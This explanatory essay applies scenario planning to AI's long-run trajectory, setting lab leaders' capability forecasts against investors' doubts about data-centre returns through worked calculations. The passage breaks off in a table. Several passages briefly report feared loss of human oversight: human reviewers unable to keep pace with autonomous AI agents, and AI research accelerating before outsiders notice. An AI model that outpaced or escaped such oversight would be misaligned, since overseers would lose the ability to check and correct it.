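# Scenario planning for AI's long-run trajectory when experts and investors disagree

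## Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners write a small set of contrasting, internally consistent accounts of the future and check their plans against all of them. American military analysts developed the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell adopted it around 1970. Governments and companies now apply it to energy, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

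AI is well suited to scenario planning because informed people disagree so widely about its future. Leaders of AI laboratories speak of systems that will outperform people at most cognitive work within a few years, while many market strategists doubt that spending on data centres and chips will earn an adequate return. Ministries, pension funds and universities have to make commitments before this disagreement is resolved.

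### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, in a way that can be checked against later events. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 30 per cent chance that the largest American technology companies will cut their AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) in 2028. Readers can later check the companies' accounts to see whether spending fell. If the forecaster makes many such forecasts, readers can also check whether the events given a 30 per cent chance happened about three times in ten.

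A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, used to test plans without claiming that it will happen. For instance, "Slow Burn", in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes a 2030 in which AI progress has slowed and few organisations have adopted AI widely. Because it is not a forecast, faster progress would not prove it wrong, but a scenario can still be poor. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual criteria: a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation already believes, and the scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case.

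A stress test starts with a plan and checks whether it would still work under difficult conditions. An education ministry that intends to train thousands more junior programmers might ask what would happen to the scheme if AI took over most entry-level programming. The conditions can come from a full scenario or from a single shock, such as a sudden halving of the chip supply.

A scenario forecast combines a scenario with a forecast by telling one detailed story that its authors present as close to what they actually expect. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which describes AI developing far beyond human ability. Such a story is vivid, and readers can check its details against events, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, the chance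 that all ten happen is only about 35 per cent.

### Deep uncertainty

One reason not to simply forecast AI's trajectory and act on the forecast is the distinction between risk and uncertainty that Knight (1921) drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The arrival of human-level AI is uncertain in this sense, because there is no set of similar events to pool the way an insurer pools houses.

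Knight observed that someone facing uncertainty over a single decision tends to express an opinion as odds and then to feel about it as they would about any other probability. They have no way to check those odds, and Knight added that people's confidence in their own judgement is largely independent of how good it is. Commentators can therefore attach percentages to their expectations of AI and still face uncertainty in his sense.

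The broader term "deep uncertainty" comes with a three-part definition in Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. It covers decisions in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the main driving forces relate to one another, how probable the various outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Conventional decision analysis needs all of this. It ranks an action *a* by its expected utility:

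EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(o(a, s))

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability, o(a, s) is the outcome of action *a* in that state, and u is the value of that outcome. With AI, people dispute every term. They dispute o when they argue over whether AI that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement, p when they argue over how likely the data centres are to pay for themselves, and u when they argue over whether fast growth with widespread job losses would be a good result.

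An expected-value calculation can fail to settle a decision when advisers disagree about the probabilities. Suppose a regional government can lend to a data-centre developer, and the loan is worth 10 to the region if AI investment earns good returns but costs it 6 if returns are poor. Lending makes sense if the probability of good returns exceeds 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. One adviser puts that probability at 70 per cent and calculates an expected gain of 5.2, while another puts it at 20 per cent and calculates an expected loss of 2.8. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Averaging their probabilities gives 45 per cent and an expected gain of 1.2, but neither adviser believes the probability is 45 per cent.

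Disagreement among informed people counts as deep uncertainty because a group that has to decide together then has no agreed probability to work with, just as if its members were simply ignorant. Lempert and colleagues argue that when the available data support a wide range of futures, contending parties will make matters worse by choosing whichever probabilities best support the position they already favour on ideological, financial or other grounds. Executives who must raise money for AI and strategists who must justify a portfolio both have such grounds. Polling more experts doesn't solve the problem, since experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised.

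Disagreement about AI does not by itself make the uncertainty deep. One side may have much better evidence, and treating the two as equals would then be a mistake. Lempert and colleagues accept that a single decision-maker may become confident in one estimate, and that science can sometimes bring opposing groups to agree, as it might on a physical quantity such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. They don't see how it could do the same for the likelihood that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. Questions about the speed and profitability of AI seem closer to the technology example, because they concern machines and markets that do not exist yet. But each question needs checking separately, because uncertainty is deep only where informed people would still disagree after seeing the evidence obtainable before the decision.

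### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

A scenario was the plot synopsis of a play or film until Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND when it chiefly served the US Air Force, turned it into a planning tool. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some much better than others. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario, in the paraphrase of Abdelwahed and colleagues, as an imagined chain of events that helps readers see what causes what and where somebody has to decide. These decision points matter most to a planner because somebody could still act differently there. Plausibility mattered too, but Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* warns analysts against keeping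 to the most probable cases, because history regularly produces sequences of events that observers would have dismissed beforehand.

Shell took up scenario planning because its existing plans depended on conditions staying much the same. From 1965 the company planned its whole chain of operations, from the well to the filling station, six years ahead. Experimental studies of a more distant future then suggested that oil would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, which made those plans look unsafe. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and tried out his approach. A 2013 account in Harvard Business Review describes Wack as a former magazine editor interested in Eastern philosophy, whom Shell brought in to hold the attention of its most senior executives.

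His first attempts failed. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles he wrote for the same magazine, recalls that the French team crossed two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market or leave it alone. The four resulting futures led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. In 1971 Shell began to try scenario planning as an experiment, alongside its old system, and its planners drew up four more:

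- a surprise-free future, lifted almost whole from the old planning system;
- a tripling of the tax that producer governments took on oil, with slower growth as a consequence;
- economic growth at half the expected rate;
- a shift from oil towards coal and nuclear power.

These scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top management could do nothing with them because they set out the uncertainties without giving managers a basis for reasoning about them. The managers were used to gambling millions on exploratory wells, where they had geological theory to guide their judgement.

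Wack's remedy was to look for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which people can be sure will affect towns downstream within days. His team studied each oil-producing country in turn. Within about five years Iran would be pumping more oil than the industry was finding there, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia could pump far more but had no use for the extra revenue. No producer had both ample reserves and a strong need to spend the proceeds, while demand for oil imports was rising steeply in the United States, Western Europe and Japan.

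In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation, and the scenarios differed in whether markets, governments or nobody found a solution. In the B family, supply somehow remained sufficient. Wack's team built this family largely to show managers what would have to happen for their existing expectations to hold. One B scenario required ten years of low economic growth. Another, which was deliberately artificial, assumed that everyone would cope through goodwill. The third, the "three-miracles" scenario, required oil companies to find very large reserves in every region at once, producers to deplete their fields to suit consumers, and no wars or accidents to occur, since there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 per cent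 chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If there were four regions and their chances were independent, the probability that all four would do so would be below 1 per cent.

Shell's 1972 scenarios contained the mechanism behind the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, a market so tight that producers could gain by holding oil back, but they did not foretell the embargo itself. They placed the disruption two years too late and, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, dealt with producer revenues and oil supply, not with war. In the months after the 1972 presentation, well before the embargo, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. For the 1973 set, also prepared before the embargo, his team discarded the B family and treated the disruption as certain, comparing Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. It added two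 "phantom" scenarios, in which the break came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

By that stage the Shell scenarios were partly a forecast. Wack's team had predicted the disruption itself and left open only its date, the size of the price rise and how governments would respond. Harvard Business Review maintains that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction, which is fair only for those three things. By Wack's own account, the scenarios came to have a strong influence on managers once the team had predicted the disruption. How far the episode supports the method is a separate question, especially since the main source is Wack, who ran the exercise.

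Wack opens his second article, from November 1985, by complaining that a well-known futurist's six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable". *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019), by the consultancy Rohrbeck Heger, quotes him as saying that scenarios protect an organisation by helping it anticipate risks, and that they also reveal options it did not know it had. He thought revealing options was more important in the long run.

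### Three schools of method

Scenario practice has since branched into three main schools, according to Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*.

Intuitive logics is the approach that came from Shell. A group discusses the forces at work, picks out the most important and uncertain, and writes three or four narratives, normally without probabilities. Its usual tool is a two-by-two matrix, which *The Current State of Scenario Development* (2007) credits to Wack. The paper describes the matrix as the default for most practitioners, many of whom do not know that more than two dozen other techniques exist. The credit is a little odd, because Wack described his own two-by-two grid as a false start. But he objected to combining obvious uncertainties without studying what lay beneath them, so his objection might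 not apply to a better-researched grid.

The French prospective school, which Michel Godet did much to develop from the mid-1970s, starts from the belief that people can shape the future as well as adapt to it. Its practitioners use formal methods to analyse how variables influence one another and what each actor wants and can do. They then describe a desirable future alongside the alternatives and set out a strategy for reaching it.

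Probability-based methods produce numerical results, either an adjusted projection or a set of futures with a probability for each. Trend-impact analysis extends a trend and then adjusts it for events that could disrupt it. For example, if AI revenue is heading for 100 and an event with a 30 per cent chance would remove 40, the expected figure falls to 88. Cross-impact analysis also accounts for how one event changes the probability of another.

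Intuitive logics is the easiest place to start when the parties to a dispute reject each other's probabilities, because nobody has to accept another's estimate to take part. But Lempert and colleagues point out that any choice of a few scenarios from a complex future is ultimately arbitrary, and that the method includes no systematic way to compare policies.

### The terms of the AI debate, and the planner's questions

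Four terms recur in arguments about AI's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Other writers use stricter or looser definitions, so two people who give different dates for AGI may not disagree. Capability is what AI systems can do. Diffusion is the spread of a capability through firms, public services and daily life, and it can lag the capability itself by years. Takeoff is the speed at which AI improves once it can do much of the work of AI research, although the Government Office for Science uses the word more broadly, for any rapid acceleration in progress.

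Scenario planners can treat AI capability and investor returns as separate variables. Combining fast or slow capability growth with good or poor returns gives four scenarios, all of them conceivable. For example, AI could advance quickly while competition drives prices down and the companies that paid for the data centres lose money, or it could advance slowly while existing systems earn a steady profit.

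To get from such a grid to a decision, a planner needs to work out what the laboratory leaders and the sceptical strategists disagree about, and how much of that disagreement better definitions or evidence could remove. The planner then has to choose which of the remaining uncertainties should separate the scenarios, describe how each scenario runs from the present to its end state, check that its numbers are consistent, and decide whether the scenarios should carry probabilities. The next step is to decide which actions are worth taking now, given that any of these futures may arrive, and which observable facts should lead the planner to revise the set. The planner also needs a way to tell, after some years, whether the exercise improved a decision, and needs to identify which questions about AI all this work will leave open.

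## What lab leaders and sceptical strategists disagree about

Leaders of AI laboratories and sceptical investors often answer different questions. The laboratory leaders predict what AI will be able to do and how soon, while the investors predict who will profit from it and judge whether the shares are already overpriced. Both accounts could be true, so a planner who treats them as rival forecasts of the same thing will build the wrong scenarios. But the two groups also disagree directly, mainly about how quickly improvements in AI will lead customers to spend more on it.

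### The positions in late 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). When Anthropic listed its shares in November, he wrote that powerful AI working with people "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". In the same remarks, reported in Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), he warned of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control over AI systems, and promised to delay training and deployment for as long as safety required. Anthropic's share prospectus also combines ambitious plans with warnings. It describes a plan for millions of autonomous AI collaborators working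 on assignments that last for weeks, and includes a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, shares both the expectation and the worry. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said his company had postponed its own share listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

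The best-known sceptic about returns is Michael Burry, a former hedge fund manager who foresaw the American mortgage crisis of 2008. He doubts that the companies building data centres will earn back what they spend. In November the Czech news site iDNES.cz, drawing on Bloomberg, reported the concerns of three other financiers, none of whom denied in those remarks that the technology works. Howard Marks, co-chairman of the investment firm Oaktree, has a narrower complaint than Burry, that too many investors are chasing the same opportunities. John Connaughton of Bain Capital considers AI companies very highly valued and asks whether the investments can earn a matching return. Emmanuel Roman of the bond investor Pimco expects a fall at some point and thinks many things could trigger it.

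The heads of the large banks were more optimistic. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley thought total capital expenditure on AI could reach $10 trillion to $15 trillion, though he worried it might crowd out other things companies need to finance. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs expected obstacles but pointed to growing demand for AI and computing power.

Some researchers doubt the technology itself. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun holds that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, is even more pessimistic about how far it can go. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead focus on adoption, which they expect to be slow, as it was with electricity, even if AI's capabilities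 improve fast.

Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report. Its human authors found misattributed quotations and non-existent papers in the drafts, and say that every co-author then checked every reference. Their short summaries of LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor are still better read as a guide to those positions than as a replacement for the originals. The report's survey figures also need care, because what it calls the most recent large expert survey took place in 2023. That survey gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

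The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, published the panel's first results in November 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the experts expected AI to have sizeable effects on society by 2040, and that the median expert thought it would be comparable to a "technology of the century". The experts disagreed widely about what AI would be able to do. A quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million reward) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

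Skilled forecasters have sometimes underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). AI reached it in July 2025. Williams also reports that in 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the more doubtful experts on the institute's panel look too cautious as well. Results in mathematics don't discredit these forecasters' views on other subjects, but they are a reason not to treat such groups as the neutral middle of the debate.

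### What would change each debater's mind

In January 2026 Burry, Clark and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued with each other in a shared document, with the writer Patrick McKenzie asking the questions. They published the result as *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*

Burry argued that somebody has to buy what AI produces, and that total spending grows only as fast as the economy, at 2 to 4 per cent a year. He put worldwide software sales at less than $1 trillion, and compared $400 billion of Nvidia chip sales with under $100 billion of revenue from AI products sold to end users. AI might even reduce spending, because a firm that replaces a $500 software licence with a $50 one becomes more productive but pays its suppliers less.

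Patel asked whether this was the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. He thought the large technology companies were moving from advertising, worth about $400 billion a year, to selling labour, worth tens of trillions. Burry accepted that new markets emerge, but "slower than acutely incentivized futurists believe".

The sharpest disagreement was over what counts as evidence. Patel thought the pace of technical progress was more informative than AI revenue so far. He said the world would be investing far too little if one of Nvidia's B200 chips could do the thinking of the most productive people alive. Clark agreed. Burry wanted to see sales, and said nobody was yet pointing to numbers that worked.

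McKenzie then asked each of them which headline in 2026 would make him revise his overall view. Burry gave two:

- AI agents displacing millions of jobs at the biggest companies, although he added that this would not show him who had a durable advantage;
- revenue from AI applications reaching $500 billion or more.

Patel said he would be surprised if the AI laboratories' combined revenue for 2026 fell below $40 billion or exceeded $200 billion. He would also revise his view if somebody solved continual learning, so that working with a model was like working with a colleague who had been learning the job for six months. He expected AGI in 5 to 15 years. Clark would be surprised if models stopped improving as developers made them bigger. He would also be surprised if several parties could train a leading model by pooling scattered computers, because building one would then no longer require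 a single huge company.

By late November some of these tests had partial answers. Anews reported that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. By the end of October its annualised sales were $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so it had probably reached Patel's lower figure of $40 billion by itself. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to an unnamed Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The two companies together will therefore fall well short of $200 billion for the year, which leaves them inside Patel's range.

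The laboratories' combined revenue of about $131 billion a year is roughly a quarter of the $500 billion that would impress Burry. The comparison is loose because some of this revenue comes from firms that build applications and resell the result. But revenue has clearly passed the figure Burry used in January.

### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about AGI to three cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's overall view.

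Their main disagreement about capabilities is whether existing methods, given more computing power and data, will be enough for AGI. People who think so rely on scaling laws, which describe the regular improvement in a model's performance as its training grows, while doubters point to failures on unfamiliar problems. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues thought the best evidence would be whether the next, much larger models could handle truly new tasks.

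Some of that evidence has since arrived. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reports that others have independently verified it. It is now hard to argue that current systems can only recombine known answers, at least when they work on mathematics with a human expert. LeCun's objection still partly holds, because a mathematical proof does not test whether a system understands the physical world.

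The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. Factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began adopting electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But wide use does not guarantee large effects. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. They also cite a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked 20 per cent faster.

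Both studies concern systems that are now old, so they provide little information about the tools of late 2026. The absence of an economic effect was also weak evidence, because electricity showed no measurable productivity gain for decades either. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both turn out to be right. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

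One group expects a gradual takeoff, with visible improvement over several years. Another thinks a feedback loop in AI research could let a laboratory make years of progress in weeks, before outsiders notice. A third expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI can do the research.

In the January debate, Clark explained why the loop might be slower than it sounds. A team that writes code ten times faster but reviews it only twice as fast does not become ten times faster overall. If engineers had split their time equally between writing and reviewing, the job would now take 30 per cent as long, making the team about 3.3 times faster. Even if writing were instant, the team would be only 4 times faster.

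Patel objected on different grounds, arguing that if AI already gave laboratories large productivity gains, one of them should be pulling ahead, yet competition was closer than ever. But the ranking would also stay close if every laboratory gained equally, which weakens his argument. More recent evidence favours Clark. According to Williams, METR found in November that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

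From the possible answers to these questions Sarma and colleagues build three archetypes:

- Scaling maximalists think current methods are sufficient, expect rapid diffusion and a fast takeoff, and date AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Amodei is the report's example.
- Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs important additions or a replacement. The nearer wing expects AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical wing in the 2050s or later. LeCun and Marcus belong here.
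- Economic skeptics may accept early dates for the technology but do not expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later, because of regulation, reorganisation, physical bottlenecks and political resistance.

The categories are deliberately simplified, and few serious critics reject everything the maximalists say. Williams, who considers himself a sceptic, finds that the best arguments against the laboratories' view dispute the predicted speed and scale of change but not its direction.

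None of the archetypes fits Burry. He is not an economic skeptic in RAND's sense, because his main argument is about who keeps the profit and would hold even if every company adopted AI tomorrow. RAND's cruxes do not cover that question, or Marks's complaint about crowded investments, which is about price. A planner who wants to include the investors therefore has to add these two questions to RAND's three.

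### Who keeps the profit

Burry illustrated his argument with a story about Warren Buffett, who owned a department store in the 1960s. When the store across the street installed an escalator, Buffett's store had to install one too. Shopping became easier at both stores, but neither earned more from its investment. Burry expects most uses of AI to end the same way. Patel replied that if AI turned out to be important but nobody in the industry made large profits, the value would go to customers, which sounded "great" to him. The two hardly disagree about the facts here, but Burry is judging the outcome as a shareholder and Patel as a member of the public.

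Burry and Patel disagreed about how to measure success. Burry follows return on invested capital, a company's profit divided by the money tied up in producing it, and he expects it to fall at the big technology companies until 2035. Patel said he would rather own a large business that kept growing, even at a lower rate of return, than a small, very profitable one that could not grow.

Suppose a software company earns $30 billion a year on $100 billion of capital, then spends another $400 billion on data centres that earn $32 billion a year. Its profit more than doubles, to $62 billion, but its return on capital falls from 30 to 12.4 per cent. Patel would notice the doubled profit. But if investors could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the $400 billion would have earned them $40 billion a year, so the expansion leaves them $8 billion a year worse off.

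Similar arithmetic applies to the industry as a whole. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, by a count that Tom's Hardware (2026) published after their first-quarter results. The level yearly payment A that recovers a sum C over n years, with a return of r on the money still outstanding, is:

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $725 billion, a 10 per cent return and a life of five years, A is about $191 billion a year. If the companies keep half of their revenue as cash after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, they need about $383 billion of revenue a year. This result depends heavily on the assumed five-year life and 50 per cent margin.

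| Assumed life of the assets | Cash needed per year | Revenue needed at a 50% cash margin | Revenue needed at a 70% cash margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $418bn | $835bn | $597bn |
| 3 years | $292bn | $583bn | $416bn |
| 5 years | $191bn | $383bn | $273bn |
| 6 years | $166bn | $333bn | $238bn |

Burry said in the debate that Nvidia's chips last either two to three years, in which case the cloud companies' earnings will collapse, or five to six, in which case people will need fewer of them. The table supports his first point, since the revenue needed is far higher if the chips have shorter lives. His second point is less convincing, because companies might keep their old chips running and still buy new ones if demand for AI grew fast enough.

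The table probably overstates the revenue needed in one respect, because buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. If 40 per cent of the money bought assets with a 20-year life and the rest bought chips with a five-year life, the revenue needed at a 50 per cent margin would fall to about $298 billion. Some of the $725 billion is also unrelated to AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined rate of $131 billion a year is about a third of the $383 billion needed with a five-year life, and less than a quarter of the $583 billion with a three-year life. The comparison is imperfect in both directions, because the cloud companies receive only part of what the laboratories earn but also sell AI services of their own, which the $131 billion leaves out.

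The gap could close quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. Even at the 2024 pace, $131 billion would grow to $383 billion in about 11 months and $583 billion in about 15.

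But that would pay for only one year's spending. If the four companies spent $725 billion every year on assets that lasted five years, they would eventually have five years' worth in service at once and would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year. The bulls' case therefore depends on rapid growth continuing for another two or three years, and the bears' case on it stopping sooner. Anthropic's growth shows signs of slowing. Its revenue for the first nine months was about 13 times that of a year earlier, but its third-quarter revenue was 47 per cent above the second quarter's, which compounds to a little under fivefold a year. Khaleej Times noted that the company also earned less revenue per dollar of computing capacity in the third quarter.

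Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to these disagreements. Business Today attributes most of an $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to computing costs, but Khaleej Times puts the company's computing spending in that period at nearly $9 billion. Over nine months the loss was $104 billion. According to Anews, $94.3 billion of that reflected changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that rose in value along with the company, which leaves a loss of less than $10 billion from everything else.

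### Whether share prices already assume success

A company can succeed and still disappoint the people who bought its shares. If its profit triples but investors go from paying 60 times profit to paying 20 times, the share price ends where it began. Burry's example was Microsoft, whose shares "went nowhere for 14 years" after 2000. During the dot-com boom, it was right to expect software and the internet to transform business, and also right to sell Microsoft shares at their peak.

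A share price can already reflect much of a company's expected success, as Anthropic's does. Its shares closed at about $97 on their first day, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion including stock options and similar claims, according to The Paypers. That is 22 times its annualised revenue in October. Suppose a buyer at that price wants to earn 10 per cent a year for five years, and that the shares then sell for 25 times profit, with profit at a quarter of revenue. Anthropic would need about $464 billion of annual revenue by then, nearly six times the October rate. If revenue grew only fivefold, the buyer would earn about 7 per cent a year, even though that growth would have vindicated most of what Amodei says about demand for AI.

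Investors are unsure what to assume. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. A month later, after a briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares, some were considering $1.1 trillion.

In July 2026, a record 82 per cent of fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey called "the AI trade" the most crowded, while roughly half denied that there was a bubble, according to a Reuters columnist in South Africa's Sunday Times. These answers are compatible, because a trade is crowded when many investors hold the same position, even if they hold it at a reasonable price. The columnist, however, called the results a conundrum and thought that both camps were becoming more certain because so little evidence existed to refute either. The 82 per cent were naming a narrower trade than AI as a whole, that of owning semiconductor stocks,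 according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *美銀美林：基金經理人科技股配置寫20年最大降幅* (2026). The proportion of managers naming it had fallen to 45 per cent by October and 39 per cent by November.

Between July and November the mood changed. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* gives the main results of the November survey, in which 169 managers with $461 billion of assets took part:

- The share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the share holding less, fell from 37 to 12 per cent in a month, the steepest drop since June 2006.
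- A record net 38 per cent thought that companies were overinvesting.
- 52 per cent expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months, up from 30 per cent in October by UDN's account.

Thirty-four per cent of the managers surveyed named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, compared with 23 per cent in October, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). Michael Hartnett, the Bank of America strategist who runs the survey, read the results as a message that companies should pause their spending on AI.

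The managers were much less gloomy about everything else. Only about 3 per cent expected a recession within a year, and they held just 3.6 per cent of their assets in cash. More of them were still overweight in technology stocks than underweight, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq came first in UDN's list of the share indices they expected to do best in 2027. They worried about how much companies were spending and, increasingly, how they were financing it. HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 38 per cent chose the bonds of large cloud companies as the most likely starting point for a credit crisis. Burry had a similar worry in January, that lenders were treating data centres as 20-year assets while the cloud companies could leave their contracts every four or five years.

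The Microsoft example shows that "returns" is ambiguous in the four-cell grid of capability growth and investor returns. It could mean what a company earns on its data centres or what a shareholder earns on the company's shares, and the two can differ for a decade or longer. A government that expects to tax data-centre profits cares about the company's earnings, while a pension fund that owns the shares cares about the shareholder's. Planners need to choose one meaning before they write the scenarios.

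### Interests and inside information

Laboratory leaders have the most to gain from being believed. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep more than $18 billion, Business Today reported, so they have not been cashing out. Their warnings about danger are harder to interpret, because a promise to slow down could cost the company money, while describing a product as dangerously powerful can also help sell it.

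These leaders also know things that outsiders do not. Lee and Thompson (2026) point out in *The five most important debates in AI right now* that laboratories use their best models internally before anyone else sees them. That knowledge deserves weight on questions of capability and takeoff, but laboratories can still draw unsound conclusions from it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the report's argument about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a survey of model use that METR considered too small and too coarsely worded. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it, so the company may have underestimated its own technology's effects in this case.

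Investors know less about unreleased models and more about debt, depreciation and past booms. They have interests too. Burry publishes investment analysis and is famous for predicting a crash, and fund managers who have just sold technology shares will look better if those shares fall. The bankers' optimism should count for less than either, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were the lead underwriters of Anthropic's share offering and will earn more fees if the building continues. LeCun also has a stake, because he has proposed a rival design for AI systems.

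The sums that technology companies are spending might seem to settle the matter in the laboratories' favour, because few people would risk hundreds of billions of dollars on a guess. Sarma and colleagues accept that spending on this scale sets the present boom apart from earlier ones, but they give three reasons for caution:

- The biggest spenders are often the companies making the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other and cannot serve as independent confirmation.
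- A company may spend because it fears that a rival will reach powerful AI first, even if it privately thinks the chance is small.
- A few very rich companies with few comparably attractive investments might spend this much without being especially confident.

The contracts between these companies add to the circularity. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure, 11 times its annualised revenue in October. Its suppliers can count those commitments as future demand when they decide how many data centres to build, but the commitments rest on Anthropic's forecast of its growth. Payments from customers are better evidence, because a customer who pays for Claude is not betting on AGI. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than a tenth, so most of the demand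 comes from a wide range of buyers. However, some of those buyers may be spending investors' money and would stop paying if the investment ended.

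## Finding out how much of the disagreement can be removed

Some of the dispute over AI would disappear if both sides used the same definitions, looked at the same evidence and heard each other's reasons. Planners need scenarios for whatever is left. To find it, a planner fixes definitions and dates, asks each side for probabilities, has them exchange reasons, asks for probabilities again and records the questions whose answers would most change those probabilities.

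Definitions come first because they can shift an answer by decades, as they did in the 2023 expert survey. Sarma and colleagues report that even with a single definition, the framing of the question can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. But they also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

In the earlier example of a regional government that might lend to a data-centre developer, one adviser put the chance of good returns at 70 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. Suppose the government defines good returns as at least 10 per cent a year, up to the end of 2032, on data centres that open in 2027. The optimist had been thinking of share prices and comes down to 60 per cent. The pessimist hears new evidence about demand for older chips and goes up to 25 per cent. They then find a crux, which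 is whether customers will still be renting all of the 2027 chips in 2030.

| | Chance that customers still rent all the chips in 2030 | Chance of good returns if they do | Chance of good returns if they don't | Overall chance of good returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 75% | 25% | 60% |
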